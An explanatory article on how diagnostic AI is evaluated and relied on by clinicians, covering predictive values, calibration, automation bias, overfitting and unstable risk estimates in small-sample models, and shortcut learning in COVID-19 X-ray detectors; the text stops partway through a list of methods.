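# Clinicians' reliance on diagnostic AI and the overconfidence of models trained on small samples

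## How diagnostic AI is tested and what it means to rely on it

Diagnostic AI is software that has learned from past patients' data to detect a condition, diagnose it or estimate a patient's risk of it. Some programs read X-rays, CT scans or mammograms, while others calculate a probability from the measurements in a hospital record. Physicians have also begun to type patients' histories into general chatbots and ask for possible diagnoses. In most of these uses, a clinician still makes the diagnosis and has to decide how much to rely on the software's output, usually without knowing how many similar patients the software learned from.

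### From a scan to an alert

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes how one large academic health system uses AI to check CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. A physician who suspects an embolism, for example in a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath, orders a scan. The scan joins the queue for a radiologist, and a neural network trained on more than 15,000 expert-annotated scans checks it for a clot. If the network detects one, the software moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows a bright orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious spot. If not, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The radiologist then reads the scan and signs a report, which may disagree with the software.

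The software normally bases a yes or no of this kind on a score that the network computes. It raises an alert when the score reaches a cut-off that someone has chosen, called the decision threshold. A lower threshold catches more clots but also produces more false alarms.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that choosing the threshold is more a medical question than a statistical one. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumor is to be malignant. The usual recommendation is to consider advanced surgery when the probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine women who have advanced surgery for a benign tumor for every woman who has it for a cancer. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so two hospitals could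 use the same model and flag very different numbers of tumors.

### What an alarm is worth

Van Calster and colleagues give the counts for ADNEX at the 10% threshold in 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. The model put 578 women at high risk, and 414 of them had cancer. It put 316 at low risk, and 20 of them had cancer. Three measures come out of these counts:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
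- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition whom the test does not flag: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 414 of 578, or 72%.

A clinician looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value. Sensitivity and specificity start from patients whose diagnosis is already known, and the clinician doesn't know it yet. The trouble is that the predictive value depends on how common the condition is among the patients tested. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the formula:

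PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and a clinic runs it on 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have the disease. The test flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy patients. The clinic gets 108 alarms and 99 of them are false, a positive predictive value of about 8%. Nothing has malfunctioned here. The test gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 patients, and a brochure could truthfully call it 90% accurate. (Software that never raised an alarm at all would be 99% accurate on the same patients, which is a good reason to be wary of accuracy as a measure.)

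In a specialist ward where 300 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the same test produces 270 true alarms and 70 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 79%. Altman and Bland give the example of a liver scan whose positive predictive value was 88% in a study where three quarters of the patients had an abnormality. If only a quarter had one, it would be 45%.

### Ranking patients and stating their risk

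Many tools show the clinician a probability, which, unlike a yes or no, can be too high or too low. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. The usual measure is the c-statistic, also called the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often patients have the condition. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a stated risk of 20% have the condition.

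A model can rank patients correctly and still badly misstate their risks. Suppose 300 patients fall into three groups of 100, in which 2, 10 and 30 patients have a disease. A model ranks the groups correctly but gives them risks of 20%, 50% and 90%, when the true risks are 2%, 10% and 30%. Its probabilities add up to 160 expected cases, but there are only 42. Its c-statistic is 0.76, the same as that of a model that gives the correct risks, because the c-statistic depends only on the order. A clinician who treats everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more would treat 100 patients using the correct model and all 300 using the exaggerated one. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery.

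*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, two tools that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on two million British patients. They ranked patients by risk almost equally well, with scores of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, but Framingham overestimated the risks. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206.

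A model's stated risks can also be too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. This is the most measurable form of overconfidence. Statisticians detect it with the calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when the stated risks are too extreme. If a model had a slope of 0.63 and nothing else wrong with it, about 80% of patients with a stated risk of 90% would have the condition, as would about 20% of those with a stated risk of 10%.

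Published studies often don't report calibration. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a systematic review, found that 82% of articles testing such scores on new patients reported discrimination and 18% reported calibration.

### Training data, test data and external validation

All of these figures depend on which patients the model is tested on. Developers build a model from training data, which are records or images of patients whose diagnosis is known, and adjust it until its outputs fit those diagnoses. Testing the model on those same patients tends to overstate its performance, because it has partly fitted chance patterns in their data (overfitting).

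Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, used data on 20,207 trauma patients to measure how sample size affects a model's apparent performance. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, built a model on each to predict death in hospital, and tested each model on the same patients used to build it. Ten of the fourteen inputs were pure noise. A model built on all the patients had a c-statistic of 0.815. In small samples, the apparent c-statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was, on average, well above the true value. In very large samples, the gap nearly disappeared.

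Models therefore need to be tested on data from patients who played no part in the training. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) distinguishes internal validation, which uses the same patient population that supplied the training data, from external validation, which uses patients from another place or time. The ADNEX figures above come from an external validation. The developers built the model on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women in the validation entered the study between 2015 and 2019. The model still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities predicted.

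Calibration often worsens when a model is used in a new setting. If a disease is more common at a university hospital than at a regional one, a model developed at the first will tend to overstate the risk at the second. Differences in prevalence aren't the only cause. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model for blocked coronary arteries, built on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centers. When it was tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its predicted risks were too high and too extreme (a calibration slope of 0.63). The disease was more common in Innsbruck than in the training data (44% against 31%), so the difference in prevalence alone would have made the predicted risks too low.

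Collins and colleagues object to calling a model "validated" at all, because the word suggests approval when it may mean only that someone tested the model, possibly in a small study and possibly with poor results. Performance also varies between places and periods, so no single study can establish it for all of them.

### Reliance, and how it differs from trust

Even a well-tested model helps a patient only if someone acts on its output. Reliance is what the clinician does with that output, whether following it, adjusting to it or overriding it, while trust is an attitude toward the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject and argues for distinguishing the two, since people can distrust a system and still have to depend on it, or trust it without checking whether it deserves it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*,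 a scoping review, also warns that clinicians' behavior can change while the confidence they report stays the same. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about reliance.

Whether a given act of reliance was a good one depends on whether the AI was right.

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
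| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance (an error of commission or omission) | Appropriate override |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without weighing the evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, called an error of commission, or to miss a problem because no alarm came, called an error of omission. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described this bias in aviation. The review's clearest experimental estimate of it in medicine comes from a study of radiologists reading mammograms.

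Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured the errors people make when software misses a danger and when it gives a false alarm. They asked 120 medical students near the end of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous drug on the list. For some patients there was no alert software, for some the alerts were correct, and for some the software failed to warn about the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. Without software, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8%, and faulty software raised it to 78%. The students also left out the safe drug in 64% of cases with a false alarm, compared with 7% without software. The instructions had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. These were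 students prescribing in a simulation, so the percentages don't carry over to experienced doctors.

Under-reliance on diagnostic AI gets less attention than over-reliance but can do as much harm. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians rejected correct advice more often than they accepted bad advice. According to the paper, novices tend to over-rely on AI because they are worse at spotting errors, while experts may under-rely on it.

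### Why agreement is not enough

Hospitals can easily count how often their clinicians agree with the AI, but a high rate of agreement is not evidence of either over-reliance or success. Suppose the AI gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 of 100 cases, and two radiologists each agree with it in 90 cases. The first follows all 90 right answers and overrides the 10 wrong ones, so she is right every time. The second follows all 10 wrong answers and overrides 10 of the right ones, so he is wrong in 20 cases.

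In a study of software that flags lung clots, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged in the first year after it arrived, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. The researchers say that either explanation fits, and the agreement rate can't be used to tell which is right.

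Telling them apart takes two more pieces of information. One is what the clinician would have concluded without the AI, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people commit to an answer before seeing the advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) did this with physicians and a customized chatbot. Physicians averaged 75% on written cases with conventional resources and 82% after also seeing the chatbot's analysis. Because the first answers were recorded, the researchers could see that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps had risen in 36% of cases and fallen in 8%, declines that the average alone would have hidden.

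Judging whether someone relied on an AI appropriately also requires a trustworthy verdict on who was right, and medicine doesn't always have one. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI. The AI's help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, as scored against the labels in the public database that supplied the images. Then a panel of one radiologist and two trainees graded the same images and judged 23 of them too uncertain to call. On the remaining 27, the gain shrank to 2.4 percentage points, which could have been chance. The panel members often disagreed before they conferred, so their verdict is open to dispute too. If the reference answer changes, the same decision can be reclassified from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

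A clinician can also act sensibly and still be misled. When the invented model above reports a 90% risk, a doctor who starts treatment is responding reasonably, but 70 of every 100 such patients don't have the disease. More vigilance would not necessarily reveal the error, because it lies in the model's estimate. With a well-calibrated model, the fault can lie entirely with a doctor who ignores it. Any diagnostic AI in use therefore needs different evidence to establish whether its confidence is warranted and whether clinicians rely on it appropriately.

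## A heart-attack risk model trained on 500 patients

If the developers of a risk model had recruited a different 500 patients from the same hospitals, they would have built a different model, and it would have given some patients a different risk. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, measured how large these differences can be. They used records from GUSTO-I, a trial published in 1993 that compared clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, and built the same kind of model on the full data and on 500 patients. The model trained on 500 patients appeared to rank patients as well as the one trained on the full data, but some patients' risk estimates depended heavily on which people were in the sample.

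### The same method with 40,830 patients and with 500

The GUSTO-I data cover 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. Riley and colleagues used data from all the patients to build a model that uses eight predictors, including age, sex, blood pressure and previous heart attack, to estimate the risk of dying within 30 days. They used logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted values and turns the total into a probability. They also applied a lasso penalty, which pulls the weights toward zero to limit overfitting.

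They then drew 500 of the patients at random, 35 of whom had died, and repeated the whole procedure. The c-statistic was 0.80 for the full model and 0.82 for the small one. A developer who had only the 500 patients might reasonably have thought the model promising. (The extra 0.02 is no sign of quality, since small samples tend to inflate the apparent c-statistic.)

Ideally, the researchers would have collected hundreds of fresh samples of 500 and built a model on each. The bootstrap imitates this by treating the one available sample as if it were the whole population:

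1. Build the model on the original patients and record the risk it gives each of them.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original patients, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some patients will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Build a new model on this resample, repeating every step of the original method, including any selection of predictors.
4. Use the new model to calculate a risk for every patient in the original data.
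5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.
6. Compare each patient's original risk with all the risks from the new models.

The number of deaths alone usually ranges from about 24 to 46 across resamples of the 500 patients, so models trained on different resamples can differ a lot. The spread of one patient's predicted risks across these models is a measure of prediction instability.

| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
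|---|---|---|
| Deaths per predictor | about 356 | about 4 |
| C-statistic | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Range of new risks for a patient with an original risk of 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |
| Average change in risk, across all patients | 0.3 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |
| Average change for the worst-affected patient | 2.7 percentage points | 14 percentage points |

The range of 0% to 80% is the most dramatic way to describe the small model. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, repeated the exercise with 10,000 resamples and reported 95% intervals, which leave out the most extreme models. One patient had a stated risk of 24% and an interval of about 8% to 58%, which is still too wide to tell a fairly low risk from a very high one. The average change of 2.3 points is less reassuring than it looks, because the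 average risk of death was only 7% and most patients had low risks that could not fall much further.

The bootstrap can also understate the problem. Every resample comes from the same 500 people, so if they are unusual by chance, all the new models will reflect that. Resampling also cannot show whether the training data differ systematically from the patients on whom a hospital will use the tool.

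### Why the c-statistic looked fine

The c-statistic depends only on how the model ranks the two patients in each pair of one who died and one who survived. With 35 deaths and 465 survivors, there are 16,275 pairs. Each survivor appears in 35 of them, or 0.2%, so changing one survivor's predicted risk from 5% to 60% would change the c-statistic by at most 0.002.

The small-sample models' instability was clearer in their calibration than in their c-statistics. When Riley and colleagues applied each of the resampled models to the original 500 patients, 95% of the c-statistics fell between 0.77 and 0.82, and a developer looking only at this range would conclude that the model was stable. But the calibration curves, which plot predicted risk against observed deaths, varied widely, while those for models built on the full data nearly coincided.

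### How overfitting makes risks too extreme

Models built on different small samples disagree with one another, but they tend to share one fault: their stated risks are too extreme.

To see why, suppose the hospitals had also recorded whether each patient was born on an even date, which has no effect on surviving a heart attack. By chance, 22 of the 35 patients who died might have even birthdays, compared with half of the survivors. Without a penalty, logistic regression would multiply the odds of death by about 1.7 for everyone born on an even date. With a dozen such chance patterns in the data, some patients would have mostly values that the model links to death, and others mostly values that it links to survival. Their predicted risks would spread out toward 0% and 100% for no medical reason. The model would apply the same weights to new patients, even though the chance patterns don't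 recur in them.

To find the calibration slope, a researcher tests the model on new patients and fits the equation

log-odds of the actual risk = a + b × log-odds of the stated risk

where b is the slope and a corrects for risks that are too high or too low overall. Suppose b is 0.5 and a is 0, so that the model has no other error. A stated risk of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Halving the log-odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. A stated risk of 10% means an actual risk of 25% by the same calculation.

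A slope of 0.5 is bad. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2025) treats slopes below about 0.85 as a possible sign of substantial overfitting.

### How many patients are enough

Statisticians can estimate in advance how many patients a logistic regression model needs to keep overfitting small. Pavlou and colleagues give the standard formula, which Riley and others derived in 2019:

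n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R² / S))

- n is the number of patients in the training data.
- P is the number of weights the developers will estimate for candidate predictors. A predictor that they try and then drop still counts, because it had a chance to fit noise.
- S is the calibration slope they want on average, usually 0.9.
- R² is the Cox-Snell R², a measure of how much better the model fits the outcomes than simply giving everyone the average risk. With a yes-or-no outcome it can't reach 1. If 7% of patients die, its maximum is about 0.4.

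The formula is based on approximating the slope as 1 − P/χ², where χ² measures how much the predictors improve the fit. A useless predictor adds about 1 to χ² by chance, so P/χ² is roughly the share of the apparent improvement that is noise.

For 20 weights, an R² of 0.1 and a target slope S of 0.9, R²/S is 0.111 and ln(1 − 0.111) is −0.118. Multiplying by S − 1, which is −0.1, gives 0.0118, and 20 divided by 0.0118 is about 1,700 patients. Forty weights would need about 3,400.

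For the heart-attack model, Riley and colleagues put the minimum at about seven deaths per predictor, which means 56 deaths, or roughly 800 patients. The sample of 500 was therefore too small, though not extremely so, and many published models have fallen further short.

Even 800 patients might not have been enough. Pavlou and colleagues report that the formula underestimates the sample size needed when a model discriminates well, and that developers may need to add 20% at a c-statistic of 0.80 and 100% at 0.90. The formula is also designed to give a good slope on average, so the single model a team builds may still have a poor one. In their simulations of models with four predictors, samples large enough for a typical slope of 0.9 produced a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 only 54% of the time. Raising that to 80% took 2.7 times as many patients. Even a model with a good slope can give unstable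 risk estimates for individuals, and stabilizing them can require far more data.

The sample size needed for flexible machine learning is harder to calculate. The formula assumes a fixed number of weights and a standard way of estimating them, while a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, can fit many different patterns in the same predictors. It may need substantially more patients, so the formula gives only a lower bound. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025), in *A general sample size framework*, propose simulation instead. Researchers describe the expected patients and a plausible true model, generate thousands of artificial training sets of a given size, apply their chosen method to each one and measure how far the results fall short of the assumed true model. This works for any method, but the answer depends on how realistic the assumed model is.

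Few published models meet even the lower bound. In *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 36 studies from December 2022 that used machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome in cancer medicine. Only one justified its sample size. Seventeen reported enough information to calculate the minimum for a regression model, and 5 of those met it. The median shortfall was 302 patients with the outcome. The review covers one month of research in one specialty, but its calculation was, if anything, generous, because it used the performance that the studies reported for themselves. Under a more cautious assumption, 3 of the 17 met the minimum.

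Twelve of the studies tried to make up for a rare outcome by generating artificial patients who had it. In one study, this raised the share of patients with a precancerous lesion from 25% to 50%, and the developers did not adjust the model's predicted risks back down. Artificial patients add no new medical information, and they can make a model predict risks as if the condition were twice as common as it is.

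### How many similar patients lie behind one prediction

A large dataset can still contain few patients like the one in the clinic. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, express this as a number that a clinician could use. If a doctor simply observed N similar patients and took the share who died, the variance of that share would be p(1 − p)/N, where p is the true risk. Turning this around gives the effective sample size of a prediction:

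N = p(1 − p) / variance of the prediction

Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 20%, with a bootstrap standard error of 10 percentage points. Then N is 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1² = 16, so the prediction is about as precise as the death rate among 16 similar patients, even if the model was trained on many thousands. By the same calculation, the 24% risk with an interval of 8% to 58% has an N of roughly 11.

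Thomassen and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I and calculated the effective sample size for each patient.

| Model | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (regression with shrinkage) | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 |

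All five models passed the usual tests. On 17,796 patients from other countries, their c-statistics were 0.82 or 0.83, and their calibration slopes were between 0.96 and 1.04. Yet even with the logistic regression, at least one patient's prediction was based on the equivalent of data from 12 people.

The random forest's median of 4 deserves some caution, because the researchers ran it with default settings, and variance is harder to estimate for tree-based methods than for regression. Effective sample size also assumes that the model is correct and counts only sampling uncertainty. Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients that "this number is effectively based on X people" of similar age, sex and disease stage, but further research is needed to show how well that would work in a consultation.

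Neural networks are also unstable because their training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical patients produce different models. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained networks 100 times on the same 500 simulated patients, changing only the random seed. For people with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the larger network's predictions spread over about 14 percentage points. When the researchers changed the patients as well, the spread was 49 points, compared with 26 for a logistic regression that performed about as well overall. Miller and Blume call the effect of the seed comparable to that of new data. These particular figures don't support that, although 14 points is still a large difference for the seed alone to cause.

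### Twenty correct answers out of twenty

Small samples cause trouble in testing as well as in training. If a tool gets 20 out of 20 test cases right, its measured accuracy is 100%. But a tool with a true accuracy of 83% would get a perfect score in about one in 40 such tests (0.83 multiplied by itself 20 times is 0.024). By the usual 95% standard, the result is compatible with any true accuracy from about 83% upward. A clinician who has watched a new tool get its first 20 cases right has no stronger evidence than a 20-case test provides. Raising the lower limit to 98% would take 200 correct answers out of 200.

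Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the condition. If a test set of 1,000 people includes 10 with the disease and the tool finds all 10, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 69%. Among the 15 cancer studies in Tsegaye and colleagues' review that reported the number, the median test set had 42 patients with the outcome. A tool that finds 38 of 42 has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 78% to 96%.

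Twenty-five of the 36 studies made their test set by randomly setting aside part of the data. This works poorly with a few hundred patients, because it leaves fewer for training and too few for a precise test. Two of the studies used bootstrapping, which lets developers build the model on every patient and still estimate how much its performance on those patients overstates its performance on new ones.

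### What the proposed remedies can do

Shrinkage is the oldest remedy for overfitting. Developers multiply the model's weights by a number below 1, or use a penalty such as the lasso, to move the predicted risks back toward the average. In simulations by Pavlou and colleagues, shrinkage brought the typical calibration slope close to the ideal value of 1. But developers have to estimate the right amount of shrinkage from the same small sample, so they sometimes shrink too much or too little. With six predictors, shrinkage raised the chance of an acceptable slope only from 60% to 65%. It helped more when there were more predictors and therefore larger samples. Pavlou and colleagues recommend shrinkage for most models, but not as a reason to collect less data. The 500-patient heart-attack model had a lasso penalty, and its predictions were still unstable.

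Other methods aim to reduce instability directly. An ensemble averages many models built on resampled data. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, instead trained a single neural network with a penalty for differing from the predictions of bootstrapped ones. On GUSTO-I, the average distance between its predictions and the middle of the bootstrapped predictions was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an ordinary network, with no real loss of discrimination. An ensemble came even closer, but it is harder to explain which predictors drive its results. If the original sample is misleading, a network can match the middle of the bootstrapped predictions exactly and still be inaccurate.

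Riley and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that every method is limited by its sample unless it brings in outside information. Pre-trained models for small tables are an attempt to do this. TabPFN, for example, is a neural network trained on a vast number of artificial tables, from which it learned general patterns in how columns of data relate to an outcome. A hospital can give it a few hundred patient records and get predictions without training a model from scratch. This pre-training may well curb overfitting, but it includes nothing about heart attacks. A different sample of 500 patients would still give different predictions, so a pre-trained model needs the same bootstrap and calibration checks as any other.

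#### Showing the uncertainty

Developers can also leave the model as it is and display an interval around each risk, as the CRASH calculator for head injuries does. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval of 48% to 69%. Riley and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on uncertainty that such intervals should be available so that clinicians can see when an estimate deserves little weight.

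Accounting for the uncertainty can change the recommendation. One man in the paper wanted a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was at least 5%. The model's equation gave 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrapped models was 4.7%.

Showing intervals to patients may confuse or frighten them, because a risk of 30% is hard enough to explain without a second layer of uncertainty. Riley and colleagues accept this and don't recommend showing intervals to every patient. They support offering them partly because of conversations with patient groups, who generally wanted the information. Those conversations leave open whether intervals lead to better decisions.

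Conformal prediction sounds stronger because it offers a guarantee. The tool gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, and the developer chooses how often the set must contain the right answer, say 90% of the time. The developer first measures how poorly the model scored the correct diagnosis in each of a group of labeled cases kept out of training, called calibration cases. The developer then sets a cut-off that would have kept the correct diagnosis in slightly more than 90% of those cases, and uses it to choose the set of diagnoses for each new patient. The guarantee holds for any model and any number of calibration cases, provided that new patients resemble those cases.

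In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that the 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets, while a hospital would normally calibrate its tool once. They tested this on images of colon tissue with nine possible labels. When they calibrated with 10 images, 19% of the calibration sets produced a tool that included the right label less than 85% of the time. The shortfall disappeared with 200 images.

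This result occurs because, with 10 images and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the worst of the 10 scores. If all 10 images come from the easiest 85% of cases, which has a probability of 0.85^10, or about 20%, the cut-off will be too strict.

The guarantee also averages over patients. A tool that is right for 93% of common cases and 63% of rare ones meets a 90% target if one case in ten is rare. The guarantee can mean very little for a yes-or-no outcome. In GUSTO-I, 93% of patients survived, so software that predicted survival for everyone would meet the same target.

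### Image models that are too cautious

Neural networks can also be underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their stated confidence implies. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared older and newer image models on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs from the web. Earlier research had found neural networks overconfident on such pictures, but the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, classified 86.2% of the photographs correctly, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 9.4 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's scores by one number fitted on separate cases, cut that gap to 1.6 points.

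The researchers then adapted several models to four sets of medical images, ranging from 780 breast ultrasounds to 109,309 retinal scans. The findings from photographs carried over poorly. Calibration on the medical images depended on the network's design. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers, whether old or new. Temperature scaling worked well for skin images and less well for the other three sets. When the researchers degraded the skin images, calibration got worse along with accuracy, whereas on degraded photographs the newer models' calibration had improved. Hekler and colleagues suspect that the newer models did well on degraded photographs because they had already been trained on huge numbers of similar pictures, which was not true for medical images. Their measure of calibration error on the medical images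 gives its size but not its direction, so it can't show that newer models are too cautious in medicine.

### Whether an unstable model can still help

An unstable model may do more good than harm across a population. Riley and colleagues give the example of statins, which British doctors may consider for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%. Such a rule can reduce heart attacks nationally even if the model's risk estimates are wrong for many individuals, as long as enough of the people who would benefit from treatment receive it.

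Instability also matters less when it lies far from the decision threshold. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 10%, they will treat a patient whether the predicted risk is 30% or 90%. With the 500-patient heart-attack model and a threshold of 10%, some patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in a resampled model, so at least four in five resampled models would have led to the same decision for those patients. When Miller and Blume trained neural networks on GUSTO-I, much of the spread was among high-risk patients, well above a threshold of about 7%, so treatment decisions changed less than the predicted risks did.

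This reply works only if someone checks it. Developers can calculate the net benefit of each bootstrapped model, which weighs the patients it correctly selects for treatment against those it selects needlessly, and see whether the benefit holds across samples. They also need to check which patients the errors affect. Predictions are usually least stable for groups with few people in the training data. In one model of cancer patients' need for acute care after starting chemotherapy, which Riley and colleagues cite in the paper on uncertainty, predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

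The amount of instability a clinician can tolerate therefore depends on how they will use the estimate. A patient with a stated risk of 24% and an interval of 8% to 58% is probably above a 10% threshold, so a doctor could reasonably treat them. The same estimate would be a poor basis for telling the family how likely the patient is to survive.

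## COVID-19 detectors trained on unrepresentative images and recordings

The small heart-attack model was trained on 500 patients drawn at random from a large trial. Researchers who tried to detect COVID-19 from chest images in 2020 had no such sample, because the disease was new and few images of it were available. Many teams downloaded X-rays of infected patients from one public collection and X-rays of other people from another. They then took a neural network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further to tell the two groups apart. The best of these models had reported accuracies of 88% to 99%.

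### What the reviewers found

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, searched for every paper from January to early October 2020 that described a machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. Of 2,212 search results, 415 looked relevant from their titles and abstracts, and 319 still did after a full reading. The reviewers set aside 258 of those because the papers described their methods too thinly for anyone to repeat them, and they examined the remaining 61 in detail. They found that none of the 61 models was of potential clinical use. (The published version of *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* counts 62 papers and reaches the same verdict.)

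The reviewers' conclusion doesn't cover the 258 papers they excluded at the documentation stage. Some of those papers appeared in leading journals, and their models may have been better or worse than the ones the reviewers examined.

The same faults recurred across the 61 papers. Sixteen used a collection of pneumonia X-rays for comparison, often without mentioning that the patients were children aged one to five. A network trained to separate those children from adults with COVID-19 can score well just by recognizing children. Other teams used what the reviewers call "Frankenstein datasets", which combine several older collections under a new name. Because the older collections overlapped, the same image could appear in both the training and test data. One team reported an external validation on a collection that contained both of its training sets.

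Most test sets were also small. Among 32 diagnostic models with clear image counts, only 6 had a test set of more than 1,000 images. Only 12 of the 61 papers included a truly external test. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, so nobody could be sure that every patient labeled as infected was infected.

Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays. Software could still identify which collection an image came from, with c-statistics between 0.92 and 0.9997, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with a c-statistic of 0.68.

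### Shortcut learning

A model has learned a shortcut when its predictions depend on something that accompanies the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt typical COVID-19 detectors to find out what their predictions depended on. They combined 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, none of them showing COVID-19, with 408 images from an online collection of journal figures and other web sources. Of the 408 images, 312 came from patients with COVID-19.

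Janizek calls this kind of arrangement "worst-case confounding" in an article from the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington. If all the infected patients come from one source and all the others from another, any difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly. A network can then learn to recognize the source without learning anything about the disease.

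The rebuilt detectors had an average c-statistic of 0.992 on new images from the same sources. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the average was 0.76, according to a figure in DeGrave and colleagues' preprint. The university article describes this as accuracy falling by half. More exactly, the detectors' margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26.

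The gap remained after the researchers relabeled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. They did this because many infected patients in Spain had no visible signs of the disease, which could have explained the drop. Journals tend to print striking cases, so the network might have learned to find obvious disease from the American and online images. Using simpler networks didn't close the gap either.

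The team then used three methods to identify the shortcuts:

1. They made heat maps of the areas that most affected each prediction. Some highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the letter that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side.
2. They trained a second kind of network to turn uninfected patients' X-rays into convincing "infected" ones, and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The detectors usually classified the altered images as the opposite of the originals.
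3. They edited X-rays by hand and measured how the prediction changed.

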